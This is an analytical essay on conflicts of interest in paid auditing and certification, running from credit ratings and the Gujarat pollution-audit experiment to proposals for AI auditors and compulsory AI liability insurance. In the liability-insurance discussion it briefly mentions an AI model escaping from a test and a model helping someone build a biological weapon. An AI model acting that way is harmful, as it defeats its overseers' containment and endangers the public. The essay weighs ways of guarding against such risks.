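Fitch was long a minor competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used its later growth to test how competition affected the two larger agencies' ratings. They compared ratings across industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely, so they were a poorer guide to the return investors demanded for the risk, and they were worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

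This fits the sums above, because a borrower with a third agency to turn to can more easily take its business elsewhere after a low grade. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for such differences and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The claim that competition by itself makes raters lenient is therefore disputed.

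Two studies described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) give more direct evidence about the effect of payment. The first found that, within a single credit rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The second compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

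Investors don't always want strict ratings either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Borrowers want high grades, and investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded. A checker can therefore face pressure to be lenient even from some of the people it is supposed to protect.

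In 2008, after highly rated mortgage securities had failed, New York's Attorney General reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay for ratings up front. This gave an agency less reason to please the borrower to get paid for the current job, but it still had the same interest in getting the next one.

### Emissions tests and breast implants

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. A driver can choose any of them, and the state limits the price, so garages can't easily compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages used leniency to attract business.

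The researchers did not decide where garages opened, so other local differences may explain part of the result. But garages that lose customers after failing their cars have a financial reason to be lenient. A driver whose car pollutes gets the whole benefit of a pass and suffers only a tiny share of the harm. All the garages held licences, which evidently did not remove the pressure to pass cars.

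The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how a manufacturer can deceive a checker that follows the rules. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. Under European law, medical device manufacturers chose and paid a private certifier, and PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system for years, but PIP knew about the visits in advance and its staff hid the industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

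TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it and that it had met its legal duties. A German patient argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on warning signs. French appeal courts still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

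The case does not prove that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, since a government inspector who announced every visit might also have missed the silicone. But a certifier that insists on surprise visits when its competitors don't may have trouble finding clients. Only a rule that binds all certifiers can solve that problem. In 2017 the EU adopted such a rule, which requires certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

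### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court created a system of private environmental audits because government inspections seemed to have failed. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

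Gujarat required factories to buy audits, and the court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to employ qualified staff and renew their certificate with the regulator every two years, and they could lose it for filing a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

These safeguards failed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors charged as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

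Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan persuaded the regulator to let them change the market for some factories. Their experiment covered all 473 factories that had to have such an audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half at random, and the other half kept the old system. For the chosen factories, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
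2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. This covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

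Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

Auditors' reports under the old system were often false. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported only 7 per cent of factories as over the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59 per cent over it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, but the true figure was 19 per cent. A reading in that band makes a factory legal without being low enough to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

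The changes reduced this false reporting by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained simply by better auditors joining the new scheme. Some false reporting remained. Auditors still put 39 per cent of dust readings at the chosen factories in the band just below the limit, compared with a true figure of 14 per cent.

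Duflo and colleagues then tested whether honest reports made the air and water cleaner. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at both groups of factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the chosen factories (the standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Almost all the improvement was in waste water, and the small reduction in air pollution could have been due to chance. The average reduction also depended partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Without the most extreme readings, it was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

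The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This was because factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

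The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, although the estimate of benefits depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might find ways to collude with the people who repeat their measurements.

### When a paid checker has reason to be strict

Defenders of paid checkers can argue that a certifier with no credibility has nothing to sell. Even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have charged higher prices, which gives this argument some support. But most factories there only needed a report to file with a regulator that barely read it, so few had any reason to pay more for a trusted auditor.

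Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American company whose mark appears on billions of products, is the defenders' favourite example. Manufacturers pay UL to test their goods, yet the mark has stayed trusted for more than a century. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives two reasons. First, UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down, so it already had a reputation to protect by the time manufacturers were paying. Second, the people who bought the goods were usually the people a faulty product would hurt, so manufacturers wanted a mark their customers could trust.

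Weil argues that frontier AI lacks this second safeguard because so much of the harm would fall on outsiders. He uses the argument to support his proposal that insurers do the checking, but the argument doesn't depend on that proposal. It also fits the other cases. New York's drivers, for example, wanted their cars to pass because other people would breathe the fumes.

The explanation is probably incomplete. An electrical fire can spread to the neighbours, who did not choose the toaster. UL also makes unannounced visits to factories to check that goods still match the samples it tested, and many shops and building inspectors insist on a recognised safety mark, which protects people who would never look for one. AI has no equivalent yet, though large business customers could insist on certification against harms that would hurt them, such as a model leaking their data. Paid certifiers may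 therefore work reasonably well for those harms and badly for catastrophes that mostly affect outsiders.

Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful, since an accountant who may have to compensate investors can't consider only the client's wishes. But someone has to discover the failure and prove it, and Gujarat's auditors reported false readings for years even though they could have lost their certificates. Large accounting firms have also missed frauds despite having a great deal to lose. Breuer and colleagues mention Arthur Andersen, which sold Enron consulting services while auditing it. Selling a client other services raises the profit an auditor would lose by upsetting that client.

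Licensing depends on discovery in the same way. Weil adds that to police verifiers properly, a government would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments, and if it had that expertise, it would have less need of private verifiers. This is a serious objection, but supervision can take less work than auditing. Under Gujarat's scheme, colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings for the regulator. A government could likewise check a sample of AI audits with a much smaller staff than it would need to do them all, although that staff would have to be just as skilled.

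### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Only the full Gujarat package has experimental evidence that it makes paid auditors more honest and reduces the harm itself. The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. For example, auditors who are paid more but not checked can keep the money or pass some back to the client.

There is separate but weaker evidence for two parts of the package. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose suddenly when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, but something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat checks near the end of the experiment also seem to have made auditors more accurate at other factories under the old system, presumably because they realised someone might check those too.

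Rotation and licensing have a poor record on their own, since Gujarat had both and its reports were still unreliable. They may work better with serious enforcement. The EU makes large companies change their audit firm after ten years, with extensions in some cases, while the United States requires only a change of the partner in charge (Federsel, 2024, *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*). Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of firms when Congress was reforming audits in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. A ten-year limit also does little to change the auditor's financial incentives for most of the decade, because the auditor still has years of fees to lose.

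Heavier liability, surprise visits and advance payment could plausibly make a checker stricter, but none of the evidence above isolates their effects. Surprise visits address the trick that PIP used. Advance payment is the weakest of the three because a strict checker can still lose future business. Government examiners avoid the fee altogether, but they can be short of staff or skill, and Gujarat introduced private audits because people thought its public inspectors had failed.

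For AI, Stein and colleagues suggest that someone other than the developer appoint an auditor from a pool of private firms, based on expertise. They would use government money and industry fees to pay for public and outside auditors, and have public bodies review audits by others. This resembles the Gujarat scheme, but appointment by expertise is easier to influence than a lottery. However, a lottery would make little difference at first because there are only a handful of qualified evaluators. An auditor also needs time to learn how a large developer works, so an assignment might have to last several years.

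Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI models than they were in Gujarat, where everyone agreed on how to measure dust. Two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second team could more easily repeat particular tests, or check whether the first team ran the tests it described. The second team would need the same access to the same version of the model, so the law would have to require developers to keep that version and provide that access.

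## Testing the case for compulsory AI liability insurance

To address the problem of lenient auditors, Weil would make frontier developers buy liability insurance, which compensates the people a policyholder injures. Because the insurer would pay when the developer causes harm, Weil would let it decide which checks and safeguards to demand. Trout (2025) proposes a similar mandate in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Both proposals need insurers willing to cover AI, but many are trying to avoid doing so.

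### Insurers are leaving AI out of their policies

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard generative AI exclusion to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts model wording for the industry, supplies the clause. In August, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. He found no replacement cover from "admitted" insurers, which sell under a state's ordinary licensing rules. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

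Other insurers have written their own exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026, and that state regulators approved over 80 per cent of such requests. An insurer may decide not to use an approved exclusion, but Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that interest is growing as AI spreads through ordinary business.

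Insurers have good reasons to want these clauses. Most older policies don't mention AI, and courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is unclear, so an insurer may be covering AI without having charged for it. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. American lawsuits over generative AI also grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to a count by Testudo Global that CSIS cites. But that growth began from a small number, and Testudo sells AI insurance, so it gains if businesses worry about being sued.

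Frontier developers have far less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the whole amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warned investors in that IPO filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

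A few specialists do insure AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and one of its policies covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout lists several start-ups that sell AI cover or help insurers price it, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Their policies mostly protect businesses against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, and their limits are too low to cover much of the damage from a catastrophe.

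### Who wants a mandate

Established insurers have most clearly asked for permission to exclude AI from their coverage. This doesn't prove they would oppose a mandate, since an insurer may refuse a risk at today's prices and still welcome customers who have to pay more. Their position is unclear, so a legislator who hears that "the insurance industry" wants compulsory cover should ask which companies have said so.

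Brokers, who earn money by arranging policies, have been more active. Aon, one of the largest, has called for a national framework for AI. According to CSIS, Aon's representative Kevin Kalinich told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes, imposes performance standards, and validates operational discipline". Congress could accept this argument for the value of insurance, and adopt a national framework that could make AI easier to insure, without requiring anyone to buy a policy.

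The start-ups have the most obvious interest. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded the start-up AIUC, and Dattani also sat on the board of METR, an evaluator that insurers might hire to examine developers. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they and Trout say Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire problem with insurance that rewarded safer buildings. The essay recommends market incentives over regulation, which fits voluntary insurance better than a mandate.

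The proposal for a mandate comes mainly from Trout and from academics such as Weil, a law professor. Other academics think insurance will do little for safety. The Trump administration has not adopted the idea. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

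Many of the insurers likely to sell this coverage do not seem to be seeking a mandate. That makes compulsory insurance less suspect as a way to enrich insurers, but it also suggests that developers might be unable to find the policies the law would require them to buy.

### How insurance could make a developer more careful

The argument begins with the judgment-proof developer, one that cannot pay the damages it owes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Once damages exceed what the company and its insurance can pay, the company has no financial reason to prevent greater harm.

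An insurer that has promised to pay some of the damages a developer can't afford has a reason to care how careful the developer is. It can charge careless developers more, require particular safeguards or refuse to sell them coverage. The developer also has to pay the premium every year, which makes the risk of a rare and distant accident harder to ignore.

However, an insurer pays only what the policyholder legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on the draft report of that name, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. American courts have not yet settled whether the developer or the user is responsible when an AI system causes harm. If they rarely hold developers responsible, a mandate would make developers buy policies that rarely pay out, and insurers would have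 little reason to demand safer models.

An uninsured developer may have too little financial reason to take a worthwhile precaution, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that does $30 billion of harm. A precaution costing $80 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $150 million of harm a year (half of 1 per cent of $30 billion), well above its cost. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of just $50 million a year, which is less than the developer would spend on it.

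Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $20 billion of insurance on top of its own assets. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the premium is $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer saves $100 million on the premium and $50 million on its own expected losses, which is enough to cover the cost of the precaution.

| Insurance | Saving on the developer's own losses | Saving on the premium | Result after paying $80m for the precaution |
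|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $0 | $30m worse off |
| $20bn, priced on safety | $50m | $100m | $70m better off |
| $20bn, priced on revenue | $50m | $0 | $30m worse off |
| $2bn, priced on safety | $50m | $10m | $20m worse off |

Insurance makes the precaution worthwhile for the developer only if the insurer accounts for safety when it sets the price and the policy is large enough. In this example, the limit has to exceed $6 billion.

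The insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover. But under a $2 billion policy, the precaution saves the insurer only $10 million a year in expected claims. The developer could offer a premium $15 million higher to have the condition removed, which would leave both companies better off and the public worse off.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful (moral hazard). If the accident would do only $2 billion of harm, an uninsured developer would have to pay for all of it, and so would have every reason to prevent it. A $2 billion policy priced on revenue would remove that reason. Trout notes that Weil would prefer the insurer to pay only after the developer's own assets run out. The developer would then still be responsible for as much of the harm as it could afford.

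### Trout's worse and better mandates

Trout tested whether frontier developers were judgment-proof. He estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for any one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid a claim of that size themselves, though several start-ups probably could not. He was uncertain about Anthropic, which has since filed to sell shares to the public, and that could give it more money to pay such a claim. The results surprised him, and he concluded that a lack of assets was not the main reason AI companies take too little care.

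Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He puts more weight on the race for customers, which rewards a company for fixing everyday errors but not for preventing a rare catastrophe. Competitors can also copy safety research without paying for it, and founders tend to be too optimistic. In the example above, a founder who believed the chance of an accident was 0.1 per cent would value the precaution at only $5 million a year. An insurer with a more realistic estimate would base its premium on that estimate, whatever the founder believed.

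This gives insurance more to correct, but it makes the case harder to check, because legislators cannot measure founders' optimism the way they can look up a company's assets. As evidence that developers neglect the risk of catastrophe, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research given higher priority. This evidence suggests a problem but does not show that insurers would solve it.

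He compares two versions of a mandate.

| | The worse mandate | The better mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers, and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | A wide range of harms, many of them small | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for risks such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure |
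| Who may sell | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only insurers with a strong financial rating, and none that insures only its parent |

Insurers would probably offer the worse version readily. Trout expects several of them to compete for the new customers with low prices and wait to see what claims come in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would buy from "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google's parent and Microsoft already own captives. A captive would satisfy the law, but the developer would be assessing its own risks and paying claims with its own money.

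The better version removes those ways out, but private insurers may refuse to sell it. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that a few companies might sell policies with limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. At the same rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million of cover.

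These prices are very high compared with cyber insurance, which usually costs between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent of the limit, or $50,000 to $500,000 for $100 million of cover. According to Trout, insurers usually aim to pay out between 40 and 60 per cent of their premiums in claims. If an AI insurer aimed for half, a rate of 6 to 10 per cent would imply that it expected to pay the full limit once every 20 to 33 years. Insurers are probably charging extra because they don't know how likely disasters are, though they may expect them that often.

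Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to provide policies of $2 billion or more. If the developers failed to form one, the government would threaten to make insurance companies share the risk through a joint association. Either body would probably be the only seller of these policies. Trout sees this as an advantage because a single insurer could fund safety research without competitors benefiting from it.

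A mutual would also give developers a reason to want one another to be careful, since they would all pay for one member's disaster. But they would own the organisation that checks them, and they might all prefer modest requirements. Trout notes that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a sole insurer can keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which that comparison would not matter. But Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability ignores how wider liability affects the cost of insurance, and AI cover is already expensive.

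Trout's conclusions only partly fit his employer's interests. He says AIUC did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. He prefers a mandate that would give the business to a single, highly rated insurer over a broad one that would create many customers for policies of the size start-ups can handle. A company that wanted only to sell more policies would have asked for the broad mandate. AIUC might still earn money by helping the single insurer assess developers, and it would gain from any law that made AI insurance seem necessary.

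### Would insurers lobby against liability?

Insurers can reduce claims by making developers safer or by making it harder for victims to sue. A mandate might therefore turn insurers into powerful opponents of the liability that the scheme depends on.

Trout gives three replies. Lawyers for injured people counterbalance insurers' lawyers within the legal profession. Courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance. And a study of the American laws that restricted injury claims in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had influenced them.

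The point about lawyers comes from a 1963 article and is weak evidence about a fight over AI in a state legislature today. Larger awards help victims but also give insurers more reason to lobby. The study is the best evidence of the three, but it is about insurers in general, who sell many kinds of cover to many kinds of customer. A sole insurer of a few AI developers would have much more at stake in one area of law, and its customers would want the same rules as the insurer. Legislators could reduce the danger by settling who is liable in the same law that requires the insurance.

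### Weil's insurer as verifier

Weil would replace the independent verification organizations in SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act with insurers. An insurer could employ the same experts or hire an independent evaluator, and either would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than a rule about fees does.

The government's job would also become simpler. It would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, as it does in other insurance markets, but it would not have to decide which models were safe. Each policy would cover the whole developer for a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. Insurers would charge more for systems that were hard to evaluate, so a developer could lower its premium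 by giving evaluators better access.

An insurer that pays claims still has reasons to be lenient. It can lose a client by asking for too much, and if claims are rare, it may collect premiums for many years before a bad judgment costs it anything. The longer that takes, the more the insurer resembles an auditor who hopes nobody will discover a mistake.

Weil accepts this for the most extreme risks. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, he writes, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and everything else they insure.

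For these extreme risks, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep "targeted public oversight". Keeping that oversight weakens one of the main attractions of his plan. He objects to licensed verifiers partly because the government would need expertise to supervise them, but it would need much the same expertise to oversee the risks that insurers cannot price. Catastrophes that harm outsiders are also the strongest reason for a mandate.

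He replies that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of harm. Better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. This is plausible for a model that escapes from a test. It's less convincing for a model that gives accurate help to someone making a biological weapon, because a developer could have excellent security and few claims before that happened.

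Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, and letting courts impose large punitive damages after a near miss. Damages for a near miss are a clever way round the judgment-proof problem, since the company still exists and can pay. But a court would have to estimate how close the company came to disaster and how bad it would have been, a calculation that insurers find difficult.

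### What happened with cyber insurance

The strongest evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance, which officials once expected to improve computer security. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

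Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to make companies more secure. Most victims did not have to report attacks unless personal data was involved, so insurers had poor information. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old claims a weak guide to new ones. Insurers relied mostly on questionnaires, which can miss gaps in security. For example, a company can truthfully say that it requires a second login step but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers couldn't judge a client's security well, most set prices by its revenue and industry.

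Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that competition kept insurers' checks weak. Brokers and clients pressed for light assessments, and an insurer that asked for more risked losing business. Insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case victims used the record in court. Insurance therefore helped companies limit their legal liability more than it helped them prevent attacks.

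Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, because developers can often keep incidents private and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests in advance.

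Trout answers with the insurers' financial results. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year. Insurers can evidently price a new risk well enough to stay in business, although Trout acknowledges that exclusions helped. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, insurers were already facing an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019.

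More importantly, the profits do not answer the objection. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent, but object that it doesn't reward careful clients. Trout concedes that the industry's overall results are weak evidence of how well it priced individual policyholders. In the example above, an insurer that charged $200 million a year whatever the developer did could make a steady profit without preventing anything. Similarly, Weil's observation that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses shows that insurers will price a new risk, but not that the price will reflect how careful each client is.

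Trout's better reply is that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity. If the premium rises with the number of people who use a model, the developer has a reason to release it more slowly or less widely. That could reduce harm when competition pushes companies to move too fast. But a government could get the same effect with a tax, and would collect the money itself.

His preferred mandate also avoids some of the conditions that made cyber insurers careless. Those insurers had thousands of clients and many competitors, so inspecting each client thoroughly cost too much. A sole insurer with a handful of clients would not lose them by being thorough. If it charged $120 million for a $2 billion policy and spent a tenth of that on evaluation, it would have $12 million a year to examine each developer. This is a serious answer to the problem of light questionnaires, but the insurer still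 wouldn't know which safeguards prevent a catastrophe, and a handful of clients will produce too few accidents for it to find out.

Both sides could therefore use better information. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, which it considers the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on. It also wants governments to license independent verifiers so that insurers can learn what their clients are doing. The verifiers' audits would help insurers set premiums, which could give developers a financial reason to do well in the audits.

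Legislators could test part of this dispute before imposing a mandate. They could ask companies that already sell AI insurance to quote for two clients with the same revenue but different safeguards, and to show whether clients with better safeguards make fewer claims. If the quotes are the same, the insurer is using the kind of pricing that failed to improve computer security. If better safeguards bring lower quotes and fewer claims, insurers can probably reward clients for guarding against common failures, such as false answers from a chatbot. Legislators would still learn little about catastrophes, because even a very careless developer may go years without one.

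## What compulsory insurance did for safety in other industries

American states began requiring insurance for workplace injuries in the 1910s and for cars in 1927, and Congress required it for nuclear reactors in 1957. Earlier laws on steam boilers required an inspection, which an insurer could supply, rather than insurance. Some of these rules seem to have reduced accidents, while others may have increased them.

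### Steam boilers

In the 1850s a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to the insurer Munich Re. Most factory owners saw explosions as acts of God, but some young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that careful inspection could prevent them. An association of steam users in Manchester, England, had been inspecting boilers since 1855. In 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people, the Hartford group founded Hartford Steam Boiler, now owned by Munich Re, to both inspect and insure boilers.

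In January 1871 Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, according to a Scientific American report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). They judged 163 of the defects dangerous, about one for every six boilers, including more than half of the 47 fractures. An owner could easily miss a crack inside a boiler, but the insurer had good reason to look for one because it would have to pay if the boiler burst.

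The company also developed its own construction standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them, as Brennan notes in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

Massachusetts made regular boiler inspections compulsory in 1907, after an explosion there the year before. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules set limits on steam pressure and requirements for parts such as rivets, and the legislature endorsed them, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. An insurer's inspection could take the place of the state's, which helped Hartford Steam Boiler because owners who needed an inspection anyway could get insurance with it.

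ASME, the American engineers' society, published a national boiler code in 1914. Hartford Steam Boiler was an original contributor, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014). Some boiler makers opposed the limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. Supporters formed the American Uniform Boiler Law Society to persuade states to adopt the code. Boiler makers had a commercial reason to join them, since a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next under separate state rules.

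Boiler explosions became rare during the twentieth century, but insurance was not the only reason. Boiler makers had replaced wrought iron with steel and improved their designs, states employed their own inspectors, and many factories switched from steam to electric power. Hartford Steam Boiler could also refuse to insure a bad boiler, so a good record among its customers would not prove that its inspections had made boilers safer. The inspection reports are better evidence because they list specific defects that owners could then repair, though they don't show how many owners did.

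### Workers' compensation

Before the 1910s, injured American workers had to prove that their employer was negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had known of the danger or been careless too, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Only about half the families of workers killed in accidents received anything, according to the economic historian Price Fishback, and those that did got about a year's income on average.

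Most states replaced this system between 1911 and 1920. Employers now had to pay set benefits, typically up to two-thirds of lost wages, regardless of fault. They could buy insurance or, in most states, show that they had enough money to pay claims themselves.

Many employers supported the change. They feared large jury awards, and some expected legislatures to take away their defences in court. They also recovered much of the cost, because the wages of non-union workers fell after the laws passed. Insurers expected more business. They had sold little accident insurance to individual workers, because they could not tell who was careful, but they found employers easier to assess.

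Insurers lost their enthusiasm when a state proposed to sell the insurance itself. *The Fractious Disputes over State Insurance* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes how unions campaigned for state funds, complaining that workers received less than half of what employers paid in premiums. Insurers called the idea creeping socialism. Farmers also opposed it, perhaps because they expected that taxpayers would have to rescue a failing fund. Employers were divided. Lumber and mining companies in Washington state, for example, often supported a state fund because they expected it to charge them less.

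Seven states gave their own insurance fund a monopoly, and ten let a state fund compete with private insurers. Most other states left insurance to private companies. State insurance failed by one vote in the Minnesota Senate in 1919. The head of the state's employers' association had warned insurers in 1913 that making too much money early on would "kill the goose".

Neither supporters of state funds nor supporters of private insurance had good evidence that their system was better. Injured workers waited an average of 37 days for their first payment from Ohio's state fund, compared with 19 days in Massachusetts, which had no state fund. But private insurers could choose the safest employers and leave the dangerous ones to a competing state fund. Fishback and Kantor conclude that the outcome depended more on political strength than on any settled view of which system worked better.

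Reformers also expected workers' compensation laws to reduce accidents, since employers would pay for more of them. The studies reviewed in Fishback and Kantor's *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000) suggest that the laws had this effect in factories but not in coal mines. The economist James Chelius used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that the laws reduced deaths from machinery. Another researcher, Buffum, later confirmed the result with Chelius's method, but found a smaller reduction with other methods that could have been due to chance.

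Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for differences in safety regulations, machinery and working days. Workers' compensation laws were associated with a 28 per cent higher death rate, or about one extra death a year for every 690 full-time miners. Better reporting may account for part of the increase. Buffum also found a 19 per cent rise in a slightly different sample.

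This is probably because factory owners could prevent accidents much more cheaply than mine owners. A factory owner could put guards over moving blades, and a foreman could check on sixty workers in about two hours. In a mine, visiting sixty men took a whole day because they worked in separate rooms far underground.

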